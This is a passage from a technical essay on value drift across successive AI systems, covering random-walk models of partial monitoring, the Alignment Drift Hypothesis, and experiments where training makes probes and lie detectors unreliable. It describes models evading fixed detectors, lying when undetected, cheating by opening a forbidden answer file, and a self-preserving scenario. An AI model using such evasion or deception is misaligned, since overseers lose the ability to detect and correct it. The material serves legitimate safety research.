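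Values could be observable in this sense. Suppose nobody tests care for strangers, but a system that has lost some of it writes training examples that make its successor less honest, by a tenth of the loss. If care has fallen by 10s, honesty falls by an average of s at every handoff, on top of its random error. Overseers who test honesty would restore it after each handoff and see it fall again at the next. After 16 handoffs, the average fall would be four times its standard error, enough to show that something unmeasured had changed.

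To identify the cause, the overseers would need to know how each value affects the others. Lall assumes that the engineer knows the matrices A and C, but nobody has such matrices for the values of an AI system. Still, a long run of corrections in one direction is a warning sign even if nobody can explain it, and it takes little effort to look for. Even after inferring a displacement, the overseers would still need a way to push the value back.

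Detectability is a weaker property than observability. In *State Estimation of Linear and Nonlinear Dynamic Systems*, Rawlings and Lima (2008) define a system as detectable when everything unobservable in it is stable, meaning that displacements there die away by themselves. Their example is a chemical reactor in which substance A turns into B, and B turns into C. The amount of B depends on the amount of A, so an engineer can work out both by measuring B over time. An engineer who measures only A can't determine B, because A doesn't depend on B. But B also reacts away, so an error in the initial guess about B shrinks with time. The system is then detectable but not observable.

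Rawlings and Lima also give a case with neither property, in which the state stays the same and nobody measures anything, so the best estimate is always the initial guess. A free coordinate in the random-walk argument is the same case with noise added. The overseers' best estimate is that care for strangers is still where it began, and the expected squared error of that estimate grows by s² at each handoff. A restoring force would make the coordinate detectable, because it would keep the coordinate within a limited distance of its original position even though no test measured it.

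### Correlated errors and spillover

Suppose overseers monitor honesty but not care for strangers, and errors in the two are correlated. Retraining that restores honesty might then also restore some care for strangers.

Let both errors have standard deviation s and correlation r. The error in care is then r times the error in honesty, plus a residue that is uncorrelated with the error in honesty and has variance (1 − r²)s². Suppose that moving honesty back by one unit also moves care back by r. Correcting honesty then cancels the shared part of the error in care in the long run but leaves the residue, which accumulates as a random walk. Its variance grows at 1 − r² times the rate at which the variance of care would grow without any correction.

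Even a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the growth in variance. After 50 handoffs the variance of care would be about 10.6s², of which 9.5s² is residue, compared with 50s² without spillover. A correlation of 0.5 leaves three-quarters of the growth, and r must reach about 0.95 to leave only 10%.

But several weak correlations can add up. If errors in care had a correlation of just 0.1 with each of 90 monitored values, and the errors in those values were independent of each other, together they would account for 90% of the variance of the errors in care. If corrections to all 90 spilled over to care in the right proportions, that variance would grow at a tenth of the free rate. The growth stops only if the monitored errors account for all of the variance, meaning that no drift occurs outside the tested directions. A low effective dimension therefore protects the values only if the tests cover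 the few directions in which they move.

Spillover in the wrong proportion can make drift worse. If restoring honesty by one unit moves care by k instead of r, the variance of the accumulating part grows at 1 − 2kr + k² times the free rate. This factor is smallest when k = r and, for positive r, exceeds 1 when k is more than twice r. For example, if the errors in honesty and care are unrelated but retraining always moves care half as far as honesty, the variance of care's drift grows 25% faster than if nobody corrected honesty. It is therefore important to test how training on one value affects others in real models.

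### A weak pull

The formula for a monitored value applies to any pull toward the original position, whether or not it comes from an overseer. If something moves an unmonitored value 2% of the way back at every handoff, its variance can't exceed s²/(0.02 × 1.98), or about 25s², no matter how many handoffs there are.

At that level, the value is typically about 5s from its original position. At each handoff, the pull then moves it by about 0.1s, while the random error moves it by s. An observer tracking only this value would need roughly 400 handoffs to detect the pull with reasonable confidence. Tracking many values at once would reduce that number if they all had a similar pull and independent errors.

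A weak pull takes a long time to matter. With a 2% pull, the variance is about 22s² after 50 handoffs, compared with 50s² without the pull. After 500 handoffs it is 25s², compared with 500s². For small pulls the limit is about s²/(2c), so a pull of 0.2% would allow a variance of 250s², which may be far more than people would accept. The pull could also weaken during the series. Catalini and colleagues expect training on the output of other AI agents to dilute the values that models absorb from human-made data. If that data supplied the pull, a 2% pull could become much weaker, which would raise the limit.

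A pull toward the values in human-written text would limit drift even if those values differ from the original system's. Successors would then stay near the values in the text, which might be better or worse than the original ones.

### Rotating the tests

The ten untested dimensions add so much drift in the worked example because they are the same ten at every handoff. Suppose instead that overseers test a new random 90 of the 100 dimensions each time, and again halve each displacement they find. Each value then has a 90% chance of having its displacement halved, which cuts its variance to a quarter, and a 10% chance of being left alone. On average, its variance before the new error is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.325 times what it was, so it settles at 1/(1 − 0.325), or about 1.48. The total over 100 dimensions is about 148, compared with 620 after 50 handoffs when the same ten are always untested.

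A permanent blind spot is therefore much more harmful than an equally large one that moves. If overseers tested only ten random dimensions at each handoff, the expected squared distance would settle at about 1,333. Testing a fixed set of 90 would give a worse result than that after about 120 handoffs. The tested dimensions need not be chosen at random, because unbiased errors don't depend on the testing schedule. A fixed rota that skipped each dimension once every ten handoffs would do about as well as skipping the same number at random.

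The table compares the arrangements, with s = 1 throughout. In every row that mentions free dimensions, overseers test the other 90 and remove half of each displacement.

| Arrangement | Expected squared distance after 50 handoffs | After 500 handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Same ten dimensions always free | 620 | 5,120 |
| Ten free, each correlated at 0.9 with a tested value, with proportionate spillover | 226 | 1,081 |
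| Ten free, each with a 2% pull | 339 | 373 |
| A fresh random 90 tested each time | 148 | 148 |

Correlated errors seem to protect against drift better than a weak pull at 50 handoffs, but the weak pull protects better by 500, because spillover only slows the drift while a pull eventually stops it.

Rotation works only for dimensions that somebody knows how to test. If nobody has thought of a value, or has any way to measure it, no schedule will include it. New tests may also inherit the gaps in old ones. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* warns that if developers revise an evaluator using outputs that it previously selected, they may reinforce its blind spots from one round to the next. The list of tests would keep changing while its null space stayed much the same. (The rotation model also assumes that tests stay accurate. Whether they do when training repeatedly selects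 for good scores is a separate matter.)

### Exact copies

Computers can copy a file without error, so it may be possible to remove the noise instead of correcting it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI able to do any task a human can do would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

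Finnveden and colleagues base part of their case on digital error correction. If a computer stores the same data several times, the chance that random damage changes most of the copies falls exponentially with the number of copies. A computer can protect calculations in a similar way, by performing each part on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common result. The amount of hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. These methods require independent errors and discrete data, which nearly all AI systems use. Errors would not be independent if a disaster destroyed a whole data centre, so Finnveden and colleagues would also keep copies in distant places.

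In the model, exact copying sets s to zero. The number of unmonitored dimensions then makes no difference, because values don't drift along any of them.

A successor with a new design, however, isn't a copy. A developer who builds a larger network, or one with a different structure, generally has to train it, and training introduces the error. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge a related limit even for a single system. Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but a system that learns about the world changes even when the computer is working correctly. If the system's goals are closely connected to the rest of its thinking, as human goals seem to be, some of what it learns could shift them.

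They suggest three remedies for this besides copying, all of which use the original system as a reference point. An institution could frequently reset its AI systems to a tested state. For an important decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original system and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also give many copies slightly different backgrounds and take a majority vote, which removes random drift as long as the copies err independently.

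Such an anchor could also help somewhat with new designs. Developers could keep an exact copy of the first system and have it examine every successor, so that they compared each one with the original and not just its predecessor. Errors would stop accumulating on any dimension the old system could assess. But the old system would have to assess systems more capable than itself, in a world it did not know. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making each new system only slightly more capable than its testers and using several testers, or, if the institution is cautious enough, never improving its AI.

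They also point out that people might accept one imperfect handoff to a system that would never need to make another. In the worked example, a single handoff with no correction would give an expected squared distance of 100, and exact copying would keep it there indefinitely. The usual arrangement, with ten dimensions always free, would pass 100 within a few handoffs. The random-walk argument is therefore mainly a problem for developers who keep redesigning their systems. Competition gives them strong reasons to do so, but Finnveden and colleagues assume a dominant institution with no serious competitors.

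### Which drift does harm

Squared distance weights all dimensions equally, but drift along some of them would be harmless, such as a successor coming to prefer slightly longer sentences. An estimate of harm therefore needs a separate weight for each dimension, with zero for the harmless ones.

Developers presumably test the values they think most important first, so the worked example is too pessimistic. Suppose harm is the weighted sum of squared displacements, and each of the ten free dimensions has a tenth of the weight of a monitored one. After 50 handoffs, the free dimensions contribute 50 to the harm and the monitored ones 120. The free dimensions still overtake the monitored ones, but after 120 handoffs instead of 12, and they would eventually do so at any weight above zero.

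Adding up the harm also assumes that people can tolerate a large loss on one dimension if the others have not drifted, which seems wrong for some values. An assistant that is honest, cautious and respectful of privacy but has lost all care for strangers might be as dangerous as one that has drifted on every dimension. Harm would then depend on the largest displacement, regardless of which dimension it was on.

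Partial correction looks much less effective by this standard. With bell-shaped errors and equal weights, the largest of the 100 displacements after 50 handoffs is typically about 19 without correction and about 13 with 90 dimensions monitored. That is a reduction of about a third, whereas the same correction removes 88% of the expected additive harm. With monitoring, the largest displacement is almost always on one of the ten free dimensions, because the largest among the monitored ones is only about 3.

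Which measure is more realistic depends on how far one value can make up for another. That depends on what people care about and can't be determined from the model of drift. Anyone who believes that each of several values is indispensable should find little reassurance in tests that cover 90% of them.

### Drift compared with optimising a partial objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a harsher result about what overseers leave out. It models a world with L attributes that people care about and a system whose objective includes only some of them. People are always better off with more of any attribute, but resources are limited, so the system can't increase all of them at once.

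They prove that if the system's optimisation settles at some state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its lowest possible level there. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute, and score higher, so it would not yet have settled.

A second theorem gives two conditions under which this must be bad overall. Roughly, the first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and the second is that at least one attribute the designer left out can fall far enough. Diminishing returns on each attribute are one natural way to meet the first condition. When both hold, human welfare eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the designer listed and however the system optimises.

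Their illustration is a service that recommends content. Total utility is the sum of four attributes people care about: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The objective includes only the first two, which are easier to measure. As the system optimises, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly. The same happens whichever two attributes the objective includes.

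Random drift is as likely to raise an unmonitored value as to lower it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, by contrast, the system reduces the missing attributes because it gains by doing so. This can happen within a single generation, without copying errors. Stronger optimisation of the listed attributes reduces the missing ones further, whereas in the simple drift model stronger correction of the monitored values has no effect on the others.

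The theorem concerns attributes of the world and drift concerns a system's values, but drift can produce the kind of incomplete objective that the theorem describes. Suppose random errors leave a successor with no concern for the welfare of strangers. This could be a modest displacement in value space, and no test would reveal it. If the successor were powerful enough, it would reduce the welfare of strangers wherever their welfare competed with something it did want. Indifference in a powerful system could therefore do as much damage as hostility.

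Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. The first is to require the system to leave every attribute outside its objective unchanged, which guarantees that gains on the objective are real gains. They concede that this is hard to do when the attributes are many and partly unknown. The second is to revise the objective at regular intervals, which resembles rotating the tests. If the system might do anything to raise its score, the best guarantee comes from switching it off at once. But if it wastes no resources, people can secure an improvement by putting the attributes they currently care about most in the objective, then revising it before the system has moved too far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure how much people care about an attribute by its "sensitivity", the gain in utility per unit of resources spent on it. The sensitivity of a neglected attribute can rise as it becomes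 scarce, so the right objective changes over time. Revising the objective this way requires knowing these sensitivities, while random rotation requires only a usable test for each value.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places the theorem among work on reducing risk by limiting how strongly a system optimises. Such a limit would reduce the harm a drifted system could do, but it would not slow the drift, which needs no optimisation. Optimisation and drift could also combine during retraining. If training systematically improved the monitored values at the expense of some unmonitored ones, the errors would become biased, and a bias of just 0.1s per handoff would match the typical random displacement on that dimension after 100 handoffs.

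## Simulations of drift under fixed checks

The linear model of partial correction assumes that tests stay accurate however often developers train against them. Real training could change a system in ways that make a test's results wrong. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) explore this possibility with two small simulations and a pilot experiment in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, an essay on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

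### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

The Alignment Drift Hypothesis is that an initially aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if those modifications select for alignment using "fixed and unreliable metrics". A modification can be a training step or a change in an agent's long-term memory, so the hypothesis covers drift within one system as well as across handoffs.

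The first argument for drift is an analogy with heat. A warm pot in a cold room is an unusual arrangement of molecules, and random motion destroys it. An aligned system is also an unusual arrangement, so random changes should tend to make it less aligned. But Clymer and colleagues point out that the same reasoning applies to hidden misalignment. Developers correct the misalignment they can see, so a drifting system stays misaligned only if it passes every check, and a misaligned system that passes every check is also an unusual arrangement. Some asymmetry is needed to explain why systems would drift from alignment to hidden misalignment and not the other way.

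The asymmetry they consider is a "counting argument", which makes three claims about the space of all possible settings of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts:

1. Regions of hidden misalignment, where a catastrophically misaligned model does about as well in training as an aligned one, are together far larger than the regions of alignment.
2. Paths of low loss, meaning low training error, connect the two kinds of region, so training doesn't push a drifting model back.
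3. Other things being equal, a long training process ends up in the larger regions, wherever it started.

The third claim resembles a random walk in a bounded space, which in the long run spends equal time in equal volumes. If hidden misalignment filled a thousand times as much space as alignment, such a walk would be aligned about 0.1% of the time. The walk would still return to alignment, though rarely, so this argument doesn't use Pólya's theorem. But training is not an unbiased walk. Clymer and colleagues also knew of no test of any of the three claims. If the second claim is false, the sizes of the regions hardly matter, because the model can't get from one to the other.

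### A population of drifting agents

The first simulation follows 10,000 agents, all aligned at the start. Each has a randomly chosen drift probability and a detectability of either 0 or 1. Every step has three stages:

1. Each aligned agent becomes misaligned with its own drift probability.
2. Developers eliminate the misaligned agents whose detectability is 1.
3. New aligned agents replace them, with drift probabilities and detectabilities drawn from those in the current population.

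Misaligned agents with detectability 0 stay in the population permanently, and some of the agents that replace eliminated ones are also undetectable, so the share of undetectable agents can only grow.

Even so, alignment fell slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, because the agents most likely to drift did so early and left behind agents that drift more slowly. If the drift probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average drift probability among agents still aligned after t steps is about 1/t. Roughly half of the agents aligned at step 10 drift by step 20, and roughly half of those aligned at step 1,000 drift by step 2,000. Each doubling of the number of steps therefore does similar damage, as in a logarithmic decline.

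A random walk slows down in a similar way if its copying errors shrink as 1/√k. The simulation suggests that errors might shrink without anyone trying to copy more accurately, if developers keep discarding the systems that visibly drift.

How far this helps depends on the starting population. In the first run, many agents had drift probabilities near zero. When Clymer and colleagues changed the distribution, the expected time to drift still rose linearly, but more slowly, and more hidden misalignment built up before drift levelled off. If drift probabilities are spread evenly, about half of the remaining aligned agents drift each time the elapsed time doubles. That share rises to about three-quarters if slow drifters are rarer, so that the density of agents rises from zero in proportion to drift probability.

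The slowdown also has a limit, because replacements copy only existing drift probabilities. If 10,000 agents have drift probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the slowest has a probability of about 1 in 10,000. After roughly 10,000 steps, there would be no slower agents left to select.

The logarithm is derived, but only by assuming that each agent has a stable drift probability that its replacements can copy. Developers also discard only the agents whose drift they see, so if agents that stay honest are no better than others at continuing to care for strangers, discarding dishonest ones does not slow drift in care.

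A second population model gives less reason to trust fixed tests. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a true value and a separate "alignment signal" that determines how well it scores. Models with higher scores leave more descendants. A deceptive belief has a good signal and a harmful true value. When signal and value were uncorrelated, a quarter of beliefs were deceptive at the start, and the average share rose to 34.7% across 50 runs because selection removed beliefs with bad signals regardless of their true value. When the correlation was perfect, no deceptive beliefs remained.

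One version drew its initial beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters, with only 10% from the deceptive cluster. In the final population, 31.8% of beliefs were deceptive. This comparison probably overstates the increase, because the final figure counts any harmful belief with a good signal, and the neutral cluster, centred close to zero on both measures, should contain some of these from the start.

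Changing the test questions in response to common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself, and average true value fell by 0.06. Rotating tests helped greatly in the linear model, probably because every test in that rotation measures a value correctly by assumption, whereas the new questions here still rewarded the same misleading signal. Making the signal more accurate reduced deception but also lowered test scores. Only combining changed questions, a more accurate signal and random mutation of beliefs reduced deception, by 8.7 percentage points, while raising true value and leaving scores about the same.

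### A detector that training can distort

In the population model, detectability never changes. The second simulation by Clymer and colleagues lets training affect the detector. It has four adjustable parameters: capability, alignment a, detector bias b and detector variance. The detector's reading is

reading = min(1, (a + b) × noise)

where the noise averages 1. Training rewards capability and a high reading, while an occasional small nudge lowers alignment. Over the course of training, alignment falls and bias rises, so that a badly misaligned model can still get a perfect reading.

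This happens because alignment (a) and bias (b) enter the formula only as a sum, so a gradient step that raises the reading raises both by the same amount. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0, the detector has no noise, and a nudge lowers a by 0.02. Training restores the reading to 1 by adding 0.01 to each, which leaves a = 0.99 and b = 0.01. After 50 such rounds, alignment and bias are both 0.5, and the reading is still 1. Clymer and colleagues compare this to hammering a nail into a box on a slippery surface, where each blow drives the nail in but also pushes the box away.

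Noise has a similar effect even without nudges. A perfectly aligned model sometimes gets a reading below 1 by chance, and training responds to the false alarm by raising the bias. Because readings are capped at 1, favourable noise produces no opposite response. Later nudges can lower alignment for some time before the reading drops.

In the linear model, lowering a and raising b by the same amount moves the system within the null space. Corrections never change the difference a − b. If the nudges were equally likely to go up or down, this difference would follow a random walk with nothing to pull it back. In the simulation, every nudge lowers alignment, so the decline comes from a constant bias rather than a random walk. The direction of drift is an assumption of the simulation, and the result is that correction undoes only part of the drift.

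A lie detector might work by reading internal representations that the model also needs for reasoning, so distorting them to fool the detector could make the model worse at tasks such as writing code. When Clymer and colleagues added a small penalty on detector bias, alignment no longer fell to zero. If the penalty is proportional to the bias, the formula implies that alignment holds when the penalty's pull on the bias is stronger than the nudges' average pull on alignment. A weaker penalty slows the decline without stopping it.

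### Detectors in real training

Experiments with language models confirm that training can make a detector unreliable, and show that whether it does depends on how developers use the detector's score. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained a model on arithmetic puzzles whose answers were in a file it was not supposed to open. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The researchers then penalised the model using a probe, a simple classifier for detecting signs of the forbidden action in the model's internal activity.

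The penalty nearly eliminated the cheating in both setups. When gradients passed through the probe's score, so that training could directly alter the activity the probe reads, the probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% after 150 updates (chance is 50%). This setup is close to the toy model, in which gradients act on the detector's bias. Using the score only in the reward mostly avoided this loss, and accuracy stayed at 87–90%.

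Fel and colleagues also fitted a new probe to each trained model, and these probes were 97–98% accurate. The information was still there, but in a form that the old probe could no longer read. This suggests that a model can escape a single fixed detector with little loss of performance, since honest performance on the puzzles remained high throughout. It also suggests that fixed detectors are more fragile than detectors that developers keep refitting. A similar comparison for harmful answers showed the same pattern, although the methods there differed in more than whether gradients passed through the score. Refitting requires labelled examples of the behaviour, so it helps only with behaviour that somebody has thought to look for. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) notes from earlier work that, after reinforcement learning, refitted probes for deception in general do much worse than probes for a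 specific kind of task.

Even a detector that training cannot alter may miss some cases. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) simulated human raters who preferred a lie to the truth unless a lie detector caught it. Cundy and Gleave used the detector to label training data, then trained language models on the labels. Models that learned from their own attempts lied in more than 85% of answers when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. They became mostly honest when the detector was accurate enough. Models that learned only from a fixed set of answers lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates, perhaps because they had less chance to discover what the detector missed.

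The strength of the penalty for moving away from a reference model also mattered. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. A strong penalty brought deception close to zero by keeping the model close to the reference model, which prevented it from exploiting the detector's gaps. But the raters in this experiment rewarded undetected lies, so the results show the effect of pressure to deceive, not of random errors.

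Training on a detector can also work. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used probe scores as the reward and reduced hallucinations by 58%, though part of the reduction came from interventions while the model was answering.

### The pilot experiment and the verdict

Clymer and colleagues also tested the first half of the hypothesis, that systems drift into misalignment when nobody selects for alignment. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B on Alpaca-GPT4, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers that neither rewards nor penalises misalignment. They gave the model email scenarios in which it could either act properly or protect itself. In one, the model can advise honestly on a proposed law requiring off-switches for AI, or exaggerate the dangers to preserve its own freedom.

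Llama-3-70B hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, which doesn't fit a steady drift. Clymer and colleagues could not explain the difference between the models and called the results inconclusive. A random walk could produce a rise followed by a fall, but so could many other processes, and two models are too few to distinguish between them. One reader of the essay suggested that damage to fine-tuning would normally return a model to its base model's behaviour, which might be incoherent without being misaligned. If so, values would drift towards that behaviour rather than in a random direction.

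They found the other evidence mixed too. They cited *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in favour of the hypothesis, because it found that agents' goals drift as they work. They counted DeepSeek-R1-Zero as evidence against it, because the model produced mostly benign reasoning without any training to make it harmless or honest. Most of the misalignment they had seen looked like characters from the training text or behaviour that reinforcement learning had rewarded, rather than goals that models had acquired by chance.

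They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for the language models of the time and will probably prove inaccurate or unproblematic in general. Hidden misalignment may not fill more of the space, fooling detectors may always reduce capability somewhat, or removing fast drifters may make drift too slow to matter. They leave open that more powerful systems could behave differently, since those might hide misalignment better and go through more modifications. The results on probes weaken the second reason for a single fixed probe, but it remains plausible when a developer keeps refitting the probe.

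### Drift from a gap in verification

In Catalini and colleagues' model, the drift term depends on the gap between what AI can do and what people can check, and they derive the size of that gap from two costs. They number tasks from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. Automating task i costs i/K, where K is the combined scale of computing power and usable knowledge, and firms automate a task whenever this cost is less than the human wage w. The share of tasks that AI can do is therefore wK, up to a maximum of 1.

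The cost of checking a task is wt/S, where t is how long an error takes to show itself and S is the stock of human experience. People check a task only if this cost is within their budget. More computing power does not reduce the cost and can raise it, because AI takes over the routine work through which junior staff gain experience. The gap Δm, the share of tasks AI can do minus the share people can check, then tends to widen.

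In the core version of the model, alignment τ changes at the rate

(1 − τ)T − τηΔm

where T is the human effort spent on steering and checking, and η is the sensitivity to drift. The formula applies when Δm is positive. For a constant gap, alignment settles at T/(T + ηΔm). If η is 1 and the gap is 0.4, an effort of 0.5 keeps alignment at 0.56, while an effort of 0.1 keeps it at only 0.2. With no effort at all, alignment decays exponentially.

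Catalini and colleagues derive the final level of alignment and the exponential decay. They also derive the widening gap from rising computing power and shrinking human experience. But they assume that a gap causes drift and that drift lowers alignment, so their model can't be evidence that unchecked systems drift.

It also differs from the random-walk argument in what human effort corrects. The term (1 − τ)T is a restoring force on alignment as a whole, including alignment in tasks that nobody can check, so a constant gap leads to a fixed amount of misalignment. In the random-walk argument, no restoring force acts on the unmonitored dimensions, so drift along them has no limit.

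### Selection that narrows

Repeated training can also make a system's behaviour converge. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that retrains on its own outputs after two parties have filtered them. The owner first selects outputs from a pool, with a higher chance of picking those it prefers, and the next model trains on the selection. The public then selects from that model's outputs, and its choices join the training data for the next round.

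Small preferences compound quickly in such a process. If each output's chance of selection is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward, then in a large pool the ratio of one output to another with a reward 0.1 lower grows by a factor of about 1.105 per round. After 100 rounds of selection by one party, the ratio has grown by a factor of about 22,000.

Falahati and colleagues prove that the outputs converge exponentially fast to a narrow set. If the owner and the public share any favourites, only the shared ones survive. If they share none, the outputs are limited to the owner's favourites, and the public's preferences decide among them. They also prove that when the two sets of favourites differ, the process cannot do all three of these things: keep what only one party favours, give both parties equal influence, and reach the same result from any starting point.

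The paper's simulations agree with most of this. When both parties wanted four-word sentences, the small language model GPT-2 produced them within ten rounds. The language-model test with no overlap is harder to interpret because the paper gives the owner's preferred length as one to three words in one place and three to four in another.

The proofs assume that both parties' preferences stay fixed and that each new model exactly reproduces the distribution of selected outputs. Under these assumptions, outputs that the selection favours equally keep their original proportions relative to one another. A trait that neither party selects for, and that is unrelated to anything they do select for, would therefore stay where it was. The assumption of exact copying matters most here, because it also removes drift from the random-walk model. If each new model learned imperfectly or from a limited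 sample, those proportions could wander while the selected traits converged. For example, selection for short answers could make every answer short while the model's care for strangers drifted.

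## Experiments on whether training moves models like a random walk

Whoever writes a simulation decides how its systems drift, so evidence about real drift has to come from training real models. Experimenters can record exactly how training moves a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, but this doesn't directly measure how the model's values move. Some large changes to the weights barely affect behaviour, while a small change to certain weights can remove a safeguard, so a random walk in weights need not produce a random walk in values.

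### Dilution across many parameters

So far, a large number of dimensions has been a problem for drifting values, because it makes them unlikely to return to where they started, but it could also protect them. Suppose a model has n weights, and its safety depends on only d directions in weight space. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe what would happen if fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction. They call this a null model, a baseline for comparison, and go on to reject it.

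A random update can be split into n perpendicular components whose squares add up to the update's squared length. No component is favored, so each accounts for 1/n of that total on average, and the d sensitive components together account for d/n. Springer and colleagues prove that the probability of a large departure from this share falls exponentially as d grows.

For a model with three billion weights and a thousand sensitive directions, the share is one part in three million. If each handoff added an independent random update of the same length, the displacement in the sensitive directions would typically take about three million handoffs to reach the length of a single update. Dilution on this scale would make random-walk drift harmless for safety, even without monitoring.

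To turn displacement into damage, Springer and colleagues score a skill by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the loss of skill is approximately

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly movement in each direction changes the model's probabilities. A random update of length η then costs η²/2 times the average sensitivity over all n directions. If only a few directions are sensitive, that average is tiny.

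### Why fine-tuning is not a random update

Springer and colleagues reject the null model because harmless fine-tuning quickly damages safety. In experiments they cite, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo refused far fewer harmful requests within five training steps on ordinary instruction data. A hundred harmless examples could be enough to damage safety. The damage also varied between tasks, and the similarity of a task's data to harmful data did not predict this variation.

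They also cite an experiment in which deleting a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety training, while deleting a random 3% had almost no effect. The null model predicts that random deletions are harmless, although they count this experiment as evidence against it. But the null model can't explain why ordinary fine-tuning should resemble the targeted deletion more than the random one.

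Training follows the gradient of a task, so its movement is far from random. If that gradient points partly into the sensitive directions, the displacement there grows in proportion to training time t, and the loss of skill grows as t². Springer and colleagues focus on the less obvious case, where the gradient at first has no component in those directions.

A model with two weights shows how fine-tuning can change a weight that safety depends on, even if that weight has no effect on the loss at first. Let x be a weight that matters only for the new task and y one that safety depends on. Both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is x + cxy, with c positive. At the start, changing y does not affect the loss, so training moves only x, which reaches about −t after training time t. Once x is negative, raising y also lowers the loss, so y grows at a rate of about ct and reaches about ct²/2.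 If safety suffers in proportion to y², the damage grows as t⁴.

This is curvature coupling. In a full-sized model, with g for the initial gradient and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, the weights move by

−t g + ½ t² H g + smaller terms

Even if g has no component in the sensitive directions, Hg can have one. Springer and colleagues use γ for the size of that component, weighted by sensitivity. After training for time t, the weighted displacement is about γt²/2 and the loss of skill is about γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time would multiply that loss by sixteen, so safety could seem intact for a while and then fail suddenly.

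The algebra gives the fourth-power law if the loss of skill is exactly quadratic. For a general model, the proof also subtracts an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when the training time t is small, so it doesn't establish the law for early training. None of the paper's experiments varied the training time to measure the exponent. Curvature coupling is a credible way for training on a harmless task to change sensitive weights, but the exact rate remains a conjecture.

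The mechanism is also compatible with a random walk over many handoffs. Coupling makes each task push the sensitive weights in a particular direction, but successive developers fine-tune on different tasks, and those directions might be unrelated. The errors could then still be unbiased from one handoff to the next, though much larger than d/n implies.

### Harmfulness after fine-tuning

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, on seven datasets. Three were harmless: dialogue summaries (SamSum), 100 random instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and 100 school math problems (GSM8K). The fourth was a set of 100 Alpaca instructions that earlier researchers had selected with a gradient-matching method as likely to damage safety. The fifth contained risky financial advice, the sixth contained bad medical advice, and the last contained harmful requests with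 compliant answers.

The researchers trained each model in two ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two much smaller matrices, so it can act in only a limited number of directions (here 64). Another language model then rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful).

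| Training data | Qwen, full | LLaMA, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Random instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Selected instructions | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
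| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Harmfulness rose in 26 of the 28 cases. The exceptions are LLaMA's LoRA runs on summaries and mathematics, which left the score practically unchanged. The same hundred mathematics problems raised Qwen's score to about 3.5, so the effect of a harmless task depends heavily on the model. The two sets of Alpaca instructions each contain 100 ordinary-looking examples from the same source, but after full fine-tuning LLaMA scored 1.76 with the random set and 3.70 with the selected one. The direction of an update evidently matters a great deal, and a model of random updates leaves this out.

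Unlike distances between weights, the scores measure behaviour. But both models began close to the minimum score of 1, so their scores could hardly fall. The rise therefore can't show whether fine-tuning is biased towards harm or pushes the model in varied directions, most of which happen to weaken refusal.

To connect the damage with geometry, Springer and colleagues first confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions of F, which had far larger values than the rest in each block of weights they examined. They then computed an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, from compressed versions of F and the actual weight change Δθ. With full fine-tuning, the bad-advice and harmful datasets had clearly higher overlap scores than the three harmless ones.

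The selected Alpaca instructions did not stand out, even though they did nearly as much damage as the bad advice. With LoRA, the score no longer tracked harmfulness clearly. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which makes a sensitivity matrix computed before training unreliable. They also suggest that LoRA may need the second-order terms, which take too much computation to calculate. The score also isn't divided by the squared length of the update, so a high score could mean that the update pointed along the sensitive directions or merely that it was long, and only the first would contradict dilution.

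### Evolution strategies and GRPO

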